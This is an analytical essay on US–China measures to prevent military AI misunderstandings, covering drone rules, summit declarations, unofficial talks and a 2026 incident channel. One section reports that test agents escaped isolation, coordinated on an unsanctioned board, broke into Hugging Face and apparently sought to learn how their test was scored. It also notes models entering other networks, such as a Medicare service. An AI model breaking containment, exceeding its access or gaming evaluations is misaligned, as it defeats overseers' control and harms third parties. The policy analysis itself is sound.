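|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters between autonomous systems | A drone's programmed move looks like an order to attack | How its drones react in certain situations | Crowd drones that it knows will not fire first |
| Markings that show how autonomous a system is | A machine's decision looks like a commander's | Which craft act without an operator | Use false markings |
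| Areas closed to autonomous systems | A stray drone looks like a test of the border | Where it is willing to do without them | Propose closing areas where only the rival needs drones |
| Openness about testing | Each side assumes the other fields untested AI | Its procedures, but not the results | Publish strict procedures and ignore them |
| Notice of exercises with drone swarms | An exercise looks like preparation for war | When and where it will train | Hide a real attack behind an announced exercise |
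| Human control of nuclear launch | A rival fears that a software fault could start a nuclear war | Very little, without inspections | Keep an automatic system secretly |

The first of these draws on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and agreed to consult regularly. CNAS proposes a similar agreement for autonomous aircraft and vessels, perhaps with a hotline. This approach suits AI better than most kinds of arms control because it regulates how machines behave. Outsiders can see whether a drone kept its distance, even though they can't see its code, so the agreement would avoid much of the difficulty with Jervis's second test.

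One possible rule is that drones may return fire but never shoot first. Even if every drone followed this rule, one could still fire after wrongly concluding that it was under attack. If rival drones met 100 times a day and this happened in one meeting out of 100,000, a drone would fire by mistake about once every 1,000 days, and the other would shoot back, as the rule allows. Negotiators would also need a rule for stopping, such as requiring both drones to withdraw after the first exchange.

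Past agreements of this kind have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements on military encounters at sea in 1998 and on both air and sea encounters in 2014, but dangerous incidents continued. India and China had agreed on measures for their disputed border but still fought there in 2020. Their soldiers mostly kept to an understanding not to use firearms, though, which Horowitz and Scharre think reduced deaths. Rules fail more completely when obeying them is dangerous. In the First World War, submarines that followed the old rules on attacking merchant ships had to surface, where their targets could sink them, so navies stopped following the rules.

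Openness about testing has a different drawback, which is that China may use what the United States shares about testing military AI to build more reliable weapons. Washington would have to decide whether that worries it more than China fielding unreliable ones.

Kahl warns that inspectors would have to tell military software from civilian software, and a drone that uses AI from one that doesn't. He therefore focuses on measures that would do little harm if the other side cheated. One is a way to confirm that a voice or message on an official channel is real, since a convincing fake on a crisis hotline could start a war. He also wants both countries to promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems, a commitment missing from the Lima pledge.

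In February 2020 Zhou Bo, then a senior colonel in the PLA, called for confidence-building measures on military AI and cited the 1972 agreement. But few people have worked on the details. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a later workshop, part of a project to test the idea of an autonomous incidents agreement. One participant guessed that the group had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for autonomous systems than everyone had in all previous years combined.

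### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it accept ten measures, which are not legally binding. For example, senior officials should oversee the most consequential systems, people who use AI should understand its limits, and operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

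The Declaration requires states to reveal very little to one another. One measure calls for "transparent" methods and data, but Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that this means transparent to a state's own defence personnel. (Shawn Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the Declaration.) States also promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but they decide what is appropriate. Such publications might persuade a rival that somebody is supervising the AI, but endorsing the Declaration doesn't show that a government is careful, since a careless one could endorse it just as easily.

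The measure on senior oversight may be more useful domestically. A minister who has had to review a weapon before deployment at least knows it exists, and is less likely to give another government a false assurance about it.

By mid-November 2023, 45 countries had joined, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post. By the first full meeting in March 2024, 54 had joined, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The process stopped after the change of administration in 2025, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

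A separate series of summits began in The Hague, on the initiative of the Netherlands. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) gives the endorsements for each:

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 by 26 February | No | No |

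Only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the text at the summit. They included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. The text contained 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. It also encouraged governments to share how they oversee military AI "where consistent with national security", according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. That exception lets governments withhold the information their rivals most want.

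China and the United States had different reasons for withdrawing. Just Security explains that China refused the 2024 text mainly because it called for human involvement in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Two months later, Xi accepted much the same principle in Lima. He may have preferred to make this concession directly to Biden, since he could then get something in return.

The Trump administration opposed international rules in principle. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on responsible military AI that it had previously supported, and warned of "centralized control over a critical technology". Horowitz and Kahn write in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that the United States and China both sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul. They think middle powers should continue without the two countries. This could spread good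 practice among other militaries, but would do little to change how American and Chinese forces interpret each other's actions.

A refusal to sign can also be misread. A Chinese officer might conclude from the American vote that Washington plans to remove humans from decisions, although its stated objection was to UN authority. An American could make the same mistake about China, even though, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China has published a principle that relevant weapons should always remain under human control.

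### Do the talks reach governments?

The Lima pledge is the official text most likely to owe something to Track II. Its wording is close to what the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed, and Kahl said with pride that the two presidents had endorsed the principle. But Washington had already made this commitment with its allies, so it didn't need to get the idea from the dialogue. The dialogue could have helped persuade Beijing, or at least shown the Americans that well-connected Chinese experts found the idea acceptable. It had not yet persuaded Beijing by September 2024, when China rejected the Seoul text.

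Unofficial proposals also appear to have had some influence in 2026. In June, Sun suggested extending the principle of human control to other strategic weapons, and later that year Trump and Xi reached their wider understanding on military decisions. Kahl had proposed standard procedures for communicating when military AI causes unintended effects, and IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* had proposed incident notifications modelled on the 1998 maritime agreement. The two governments agreed on an incident channel in September. Because several groups had recommended similar steps and AI models broke out of their limits that summer, it is impossible to say how much any one proposal contributed.

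The evidence of contact with officials is firmer. A week before Biden met Xi in November 2023, Pentagon and White House officials asked American participants in unofficial talks to sound out the Chinese side, according to The Wire China (2024). People also carry ideas between jobs. Horowitz went to work at the Pentagon in 2022, the year before the United States published its Political Declaration. In China, Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, sits on the Tsinghua center's academic committee.

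Sceptics doubt that the Chinese participants can speak freely or influence policy. The Hoover Institution reports that Chinese hosts need central government approval for topics and foreign participants. The Lowy Institute describes handpicked Chinese academics who all say the same thing abroad about China's "core interests". This control makes their statements less informative, but it also means Chinese officials know about the talks and have allowed them.

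An older series of Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons provides the best test of these doubts. Americans and Chinese met 22 times between 2004 and 2019, and the Pentagon spent about $5 million on the meetings, according to *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020). Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part, report in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) that Chinese participants began with prepared talking points but spoke more candidly after three to five years, and later sometimes disagreed with one another in front of the Americans. Officers from China's nuclear missile force at first sat silently along the wall, then joined the table and presented papers.

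But the Americans also wanted the talks to lead to official ones, which never happened. After Obama and Xi met in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks to Beijing. Either they didn't or Beijing ignored them. By 2019 China was sending less senior people, and the Pentagon ended its funding. Yao, who writes about the talks in Roberts, still considers them successful because they deepened each side's understanding of the other.

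The complaint that such talks serve to gather intelligence is largely correct. The American organisers said openly that they wanted to learn what China wanted and what worried it. Santoro and Gromoll admit that the United States gave away more information than China did, but most of it was already public, while the Chinese information was rare. For example, the Americans learned early from the talks how strongly China objected to American missile defences in Japan and South Korea.

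Leaders need this kind of knowledge to see that a rival is afraid, but they can also use it to work out where pressure would be effective. The American sponsors never intended the insights from these talks to determine policy towards China. A government can therefore learn about its rival's fears through unofficial talks without becoming any more willing to reduce them.

Some advocates of official talks also see them as a way to improve Washington's image at Beijing's expense. Stokes and Remler (2026) argue that if China walked out of talks on military AI, "Washington looks responsible while Beijing looks recalcitrant." A Chinese official who read this would have reason to distrust a US invitation to talks.

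Unofficial talks are also slow. In the nuclear series, the participants needed four or five years to agree on what basic terms meant. When Americans spoke of strengthening "deterrence", the Chinese heard something closer to blackmail. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams discussed six definitions in Munich more than four years after their first meeting. Nuclear weapons changed little while the experts settled their terms, but Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves far less time to do the same for military AI.

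## The 2026 AI dialogue and incident channel

The two governments resumed official talks on AI in 2026, more than two years after Geneva. By the end of November, Trump and Xi had met three times that year. They had set up a regular AI dialogue and promised that each side would warn the other about serious AI incidents, but had published only a few sentences on how the dialogue and the warnings would work.

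| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | Trump visits Beijing | Agreement to hold government talks |
| 20 September | Economic officials meet in New York | First talks; American proposal for incident alerts |
| 23–25 September | Xi visits Washington | A regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | By the American account, an understanding on military decisions |
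| Mid-December | G20 summit in Miami | Fourth meeting expected |

### From Beijing to New York

During Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that the two countries would set up an AI safety protocol (CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026)). He wanted it to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which include terrorists and criminal gangs, and he expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks (*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*). Trump spoke more loosely of "guardrails". The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)).

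The talks began about 18 weeks later, at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent told reporters that he had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Chinese state media mentioned AI but not the proposal. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

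At the 2024 talks in Geneva, American technology officials met Chinese diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. In New York, economic officials led both sides, and Greer said chip controls were excluded. Beijing therefore resumed talks without the concession it had sought in Geneva. These economic officials also negotiate on tariffs, so they meet often and can make decisions.

But none of the four is responsible for weapons or for testing AI models. Attaching AI to the trade talks also means a quarrel over tariffs could stop both. China suspended nuclear talks in 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which had little to do with the talks themselves.

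### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

The White House published its account of Xi's state visit late on 25 September, and Beijing published its own the next day. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the American text, and *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the Chinese one.

| | American account | Chinese account |
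|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes | Not mentioned |

The two sides' sentences on the dialogue's purpose match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated them together. According to the White House, both leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. After the Shenzhen summit, China's foreign ministry used "super intelligence" only when describing what Trump had said, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

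The difference in names will probably not matter while relations are good. But no country has publicly claimed to have superintelligence in the usual sense, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing break-in could argue that it was not an "SI incident". The Chinese wording leaves less room for this excuse.

AI was seventh of eight items on the Chinese list. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

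### How the channel is meant to work

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel is often compared to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987. These centers work around the clock and exchange short, fixed-format messages about matters covered by arms control agreements. For example, advance notice of a missile test lets an officer recognize the launch when it appears on radar.

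An AI warning would have to go through more steps. A company would first have to notice that its model had done something dangerous, then decide to tell its government. Officials would have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to report, and write the message. In the other country, a duty officer would have to confirm that the message was genuine and get it to whoever was preparing a response.

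The early steps are hardly an issue for the nuclear centres, because the government that sends the message also owns the missile. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out that private companies own the most advanced AI, and that Washington only encourages them to share their models with it. Some of the break-ins by AI models in 2026 came to light only because the companies reported them, and some only months afterwards. Al-Sayed concludes that a channel would be pointless without regulation of AI companies. That goes too far, since Anthropic and OpenAI did tell the government about the encryption weaknesses they found. A voluntary system can pass on what companies choose to report, but it will miss whatever they hide or fail to notice.

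Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel. The Treasury has led the American side of the talks, but a finance official could not easily judge whether an intrusion in Shanghai came from an American model. American staff would need quick access to the AI companies, the intelligence agencies and the military, and their Chinese counterparts would need the same access in China.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what either side must report. The Americans had proposed alerts for incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies record 1,000 cases a year in which a model exceeds its limits, and that in five of them the model enters a computer in China. Reporting all 1,000 would send Beijing almost three alerts a day, and its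 duty officers would soon stop reading them closely. If Washington waited for proof of serious harm, its warning might arrive after the Chinese had found the model themselves. It would be easier to apply a rule based on location, such as reporting every case in which a model enters a computer in the other country without permission.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond to a warning, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack, EconoTimes reports. A government that receives a warning might disconnect the affected network, ask questions, or put its own hackers on alert. Putting hackers on alert could look like preparation for retaliation unless the two sides had discussed it beforehand.

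Some dangerous events may fall outside the channel. In 2024 Lawfare published two examples of when a hotline might be useful. In one, an American drone malfunctions in the South China Sea, and Washington wants to tell the PLA that the drone's behavior is unintended. The AI channel, the planned military memorandum, or both could cover this case. In the other, China learns that an AI system built in a third country is gathering money and trying to get into critical infrastructure. Bessent described alerts about each side's own models, so a warning about a third country's model would need a broader agreement.

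### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to act. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relies on unnamed sources, says the report was false and that AI had helped to produce it. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) retells the story and adds that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a large language model, and that the military prepared to intercept the ship by force.

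The incident never became a crisis between the two governments, but it involved a danger that the channel does not obviously address. No American model had entered a Chinese computer, so the Americans had nothing to warn China about. They needed to find out that their own report was wrong. Asking Beijing what the ship was carrying would have tipped off the smugglers if the report had been true.

A better safeguard would have been a label on the report saying that a language model had helped write it and which claims an analyst had checked. A commander who takes such a report for ordinary intelligence has no particular reason to look for a model's typical mistakes, such as inventing a plausible detail. Dialogue with China cannot fix this kind of unawareness. The mistake was a factual error that arose inside the American system, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone misjudged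 China's motives.

### Unanswered calls

The United States and China already had crisis lines, but China often left them unanswered. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get a senior Chinese official to take his call. The two countries agreed in 2008 to set up a defence hotline. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, Biden's chief adviser on Asia, said that when Washington had used it, the phone rang for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, and Beijing refused.

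Beijing has also cancelled contacts to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing called off talks between military commanders and the regular meetings under the 1998 maritime agreement, the model for the AI incident talks that IAPS proposed.

Chinese officials have compared crisis hotlines to seat belts that encourage people to speed. Their reasoning is that if American commanders know a phone call can calm things down, they may send ships and aircraft closer to China's coast. PLA officers may also have no authority to say anything until their political leaders have decided what happened. Both explanations imply that the unanswered calls were often deliberate and that better equipment would not have helped.

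Written notifications avoid part of this problem. An officer can receive a message and pass it on without having to negotiate or commit the government to anything. The message is useful even without a reply, as long as somebody reads it. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular test messages and reports of minor incidents would help create that habit and show early on whether anyone at the other end was reading.

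### A hypothetical break-in at a Chinese platform

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

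The rest of this example is hypothetical. Suppose that the agents had broken into ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba in China, and that the incident channel was already working.

| Time | What OpenAI knows | What Washington knows | What Beijing knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | Perhaps nothing, because it believes the agents are isolated | Nothing | Hundreds of intruders are working together inside a Chinese company's network |
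| First day | Its agents are responsible, and it has stopped the test | Whatever OpenAI has reported | The traffic seems to come from the United States |
| First week | Most of what the agents did | OpenAI's account, and what its own agencies can confirm | Alibaba's records, and any American explanation |
| After several weeks | A probable reason for the break-in | The same | The same, if anyone has shared it |

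Beijing might well know about the break-in before Washington did. Under rules in force since November 2025, Chinese companies generally have to report serious breaches to the authorities within hours, while American officials would depend on OpenAI to tell them. By the time it did, Chinese investigators might have spent a day studying what looked like a large, disciplined hacking team, with little reason to guess that the intruders were trying to get a test score.

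The White House would then have to check that the break-in was not an American intelligence operation. The official in charge of the channel might not be allowed to know about such operations, and the intelligence agencies might have a separate one under way in the same network. A general promise that the United States was not spying on Alibaba could therefore be false. A careful official would deny government involvement only in this particular break-in, and only after asking the agencies. A useful first message might read:

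> At 14:20 Beijing time on 12 July, AI agents that an American company was testing entered ModelScope's servers without permission. No US government agency directed them. The company stopped the test at 21:05. We attach the network addresses the agents used and a list of the files we know they opened. We do not yet know why the agents did this, or whether any copies of them are still running. We will write again within six hours, and the officer named below can answer questions until then.

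The addresses and file names matter most, because Alibaba could compare them with its own records. The message avoids the word "accident" because a government that gave a reason on the first day might have to withdraw it later. Weeks passed before METR published its findings on why the real agents had acted as they did. Sending the details might reveal a weakness that Chinese hackers could use against American sites. OpenAI's lawyers might also object to telling a foreign government exactly what the company's product had done.

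An example with invented numbers illustrates how much such a message could achieve. Suppose a Chinese analyst at first thinks a break-in is equally likely to be an accident or a deliberate attack. After a real accident, there is a 50% chance that Washington would promptly send a warning with details China could check. After a deliberate attack, the chance is only 5%, because the details would help expose the operation. Receiving the warning would raise the analyst's confidence that the break-in was an accident from 50% to 91%, while receiving none would lower it to 34%.

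Once both governments have promised to send warnings, silence looks suspicious, whereas without a channel the analyst would not have expected a warning. If OpenAI had waited three days to tell the White House, Beijing could easily have concluded that the White House had spent those days hiding an attack. Having a channel could therefore make an accident look worse if American officials cannot keep it supplied with information.

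The same would be true if a Chinese model broke into an American company. Chinese officials have more power to demand information from their companies, but a company that fears punishment has a strong reason to delay. American investigators who already suspect Chinese firms of working for the state would read a late warning the same way.

### Shenzhen and "major" military decisions

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Chinese government's public summary of the September agreement had listed neither subject. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation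 might begin with non-sensitive technical information, but that distrust could hold it back.

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. By 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for one. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither his remarks afterwards nor the Chinese summary mentions a separate session of AI officials, so the presidents' conversation may have been the exchange.

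Back in the United States on 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, as AsiaOne reports. He described the agreement in several ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". These are different rules:

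| Action | If the rule covers "any" decision | If it covers the launch of "major" operations |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun automatically shoots down an incoming missile | Breaks the rule | Probably allowed |
| A patrol drone returns fire at another drone | Breaks the rule | Probably allowed |
| A program disables a rival's satellite without approval | Breaks the rule | Depends on what counts as "major" |
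| A commander approves an attack, then drones choose the targets | Breaks the rule if each choice of target is a decision | Allowed |

For decades the US Navy has had a gun called Phalanx that can find and destroy incoming missiles by itself, because a human would be too slow. The broadest version would therefore prohibit weapons that both navies already rely on, and Bessent is very unlikely to have meant it literally. The narrowest version would let a commander approve an operation in the morning and leave machines to choose every target for the rest of the day.

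"Major" is also hard to define because small actions can have large consequences. An exchange of fire between two drones is minor, but it becomes major if a dozen sailors die, and in RAND's war game the speed of such exchanges caused the escalation. A definition based on the target might work better than one based on the size of the operation. The two governments could, for example, require human approval for any attack on a crewed ship, a satellite or a command centre. Neither side could check the other's compliance, but each would at least know what the other had promised.

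The Chinese summary contains nothing about military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Beijing may regard military decisions as part of that general principle, or it may have agreed in private to something it didn't want to publish. Bessent may also have described a friendly conversation as an agreement. China already supports human control of weapons in principle, so his account is plausible. But the much narrower Lima pledge on nuclear weapons was firmer in one respect, because both governments included it in their official summaries. The only public source for the Shenzhen understanding is one American official, and a Chinese officer could truthfully say that Beijing had never announced it.

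### Transparency and the American lead

Bessent's public statements are the best evidence of how the Trump administration thinks about the security dilemma in AI, but they are mixed. In September he told reporters that moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. This remark and his wish to prevent misunderstandings show that he knows each side may misread the other.

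But he also said in May the two countries could talk because the United States was "in the lead". The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, and that he wanted to "put in" American best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world". In early September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

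These remarks may have been aimed at Americans who think any talks with China are weak, and negotiating from strength is an old and respectable idea. But Chinese officials could conclude from them that Washington will talk about safety only while China is behind, which gives them less reason to trust the talks and more reason to catch up. Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter after a Chinese victory suggests that he sees being left behind as close to the worst outcome imaginable. In the earlier example, a state that valued the outcomes this way had to be 99% sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. Such a state could still support an incident channel to prevent misunderstandings, but it would not be willing to slow down without that assurance.

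In the interview where he praised the Shenzhen agreement, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chinese officials could make the same argument about American models, with some evidence, since the models that broke into other organisations' networks during tests in 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic. One OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, though OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Bessent's proposal for alerts suggests that he understood why other countries might worry about such incidents, but in his published remarks he does not connect that worry to China's wish for better models of its own.

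Trump's position also mixes caution with fear of losing. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS, but he did not want regulation to leave the United States in "a deep second position", according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). He added that China had no such restrictions, though it has regulated its chatbots since 2023. Trump may have meant that Beijing does not limit how powerful its models can become, which would be closer to the truth. But a president who believes the rival has no rules will think any American rule is a one-sided sacrifice.

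In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi may be much less willing to hold back than this contrast suggests. In September, China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls to slow the development of the most advanced models and complained of fearmongering. Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out agreements with China. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, said that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

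Neither president has publicly said that the other's fear might be a reasonable response to his own policies. Leaders rarely make such admissions in front of cameras, but policy shows little sign of such awareness either. Washington issued new limits on China's remote access to chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen.

Former American officials who support the dialogue told Chow that it could also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Knowing the risks would help American officials judge whether a strange event was an accident. But they could also use what they learned about vulnerabilities to plan an attack, so Chinese delegates have reason to say as little as possible.

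### Miami and the Manchester Compact

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Their main unfinished business is trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of the tariff truce. The United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so the summit is unlikely to produce common AI rules. The two presidents could still decide at their own meeting who will answer the incident channel.

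Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, wants a broader agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" under which countries would accept human oversight of AI, disclose risks and incidents, allow independent checks, and promote beneficial uses. His office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction.

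The part on disclosing incidents could help the US–China channel most. If the G20 countries agreed on what counts as an AI incident, Washington and Beijing could adopt that definition without either accepting the other's wording. Independent checks could also help governments learn about failures that companies would rather not report. Britain has some experience of bringing the two countries together, since both signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023.

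However, the Trump administration may see the Compact as the kind of global governance it has rejected, and Beijing has usually preferred to write AI rules at the United Nations. Britain could ask for less by leaving enforcement to each country and starting with a shared definition and a standard reporting form for incidents. Washington and Beijing have already promised to exchange such reports, so they would only have to agree on what the reports contain.
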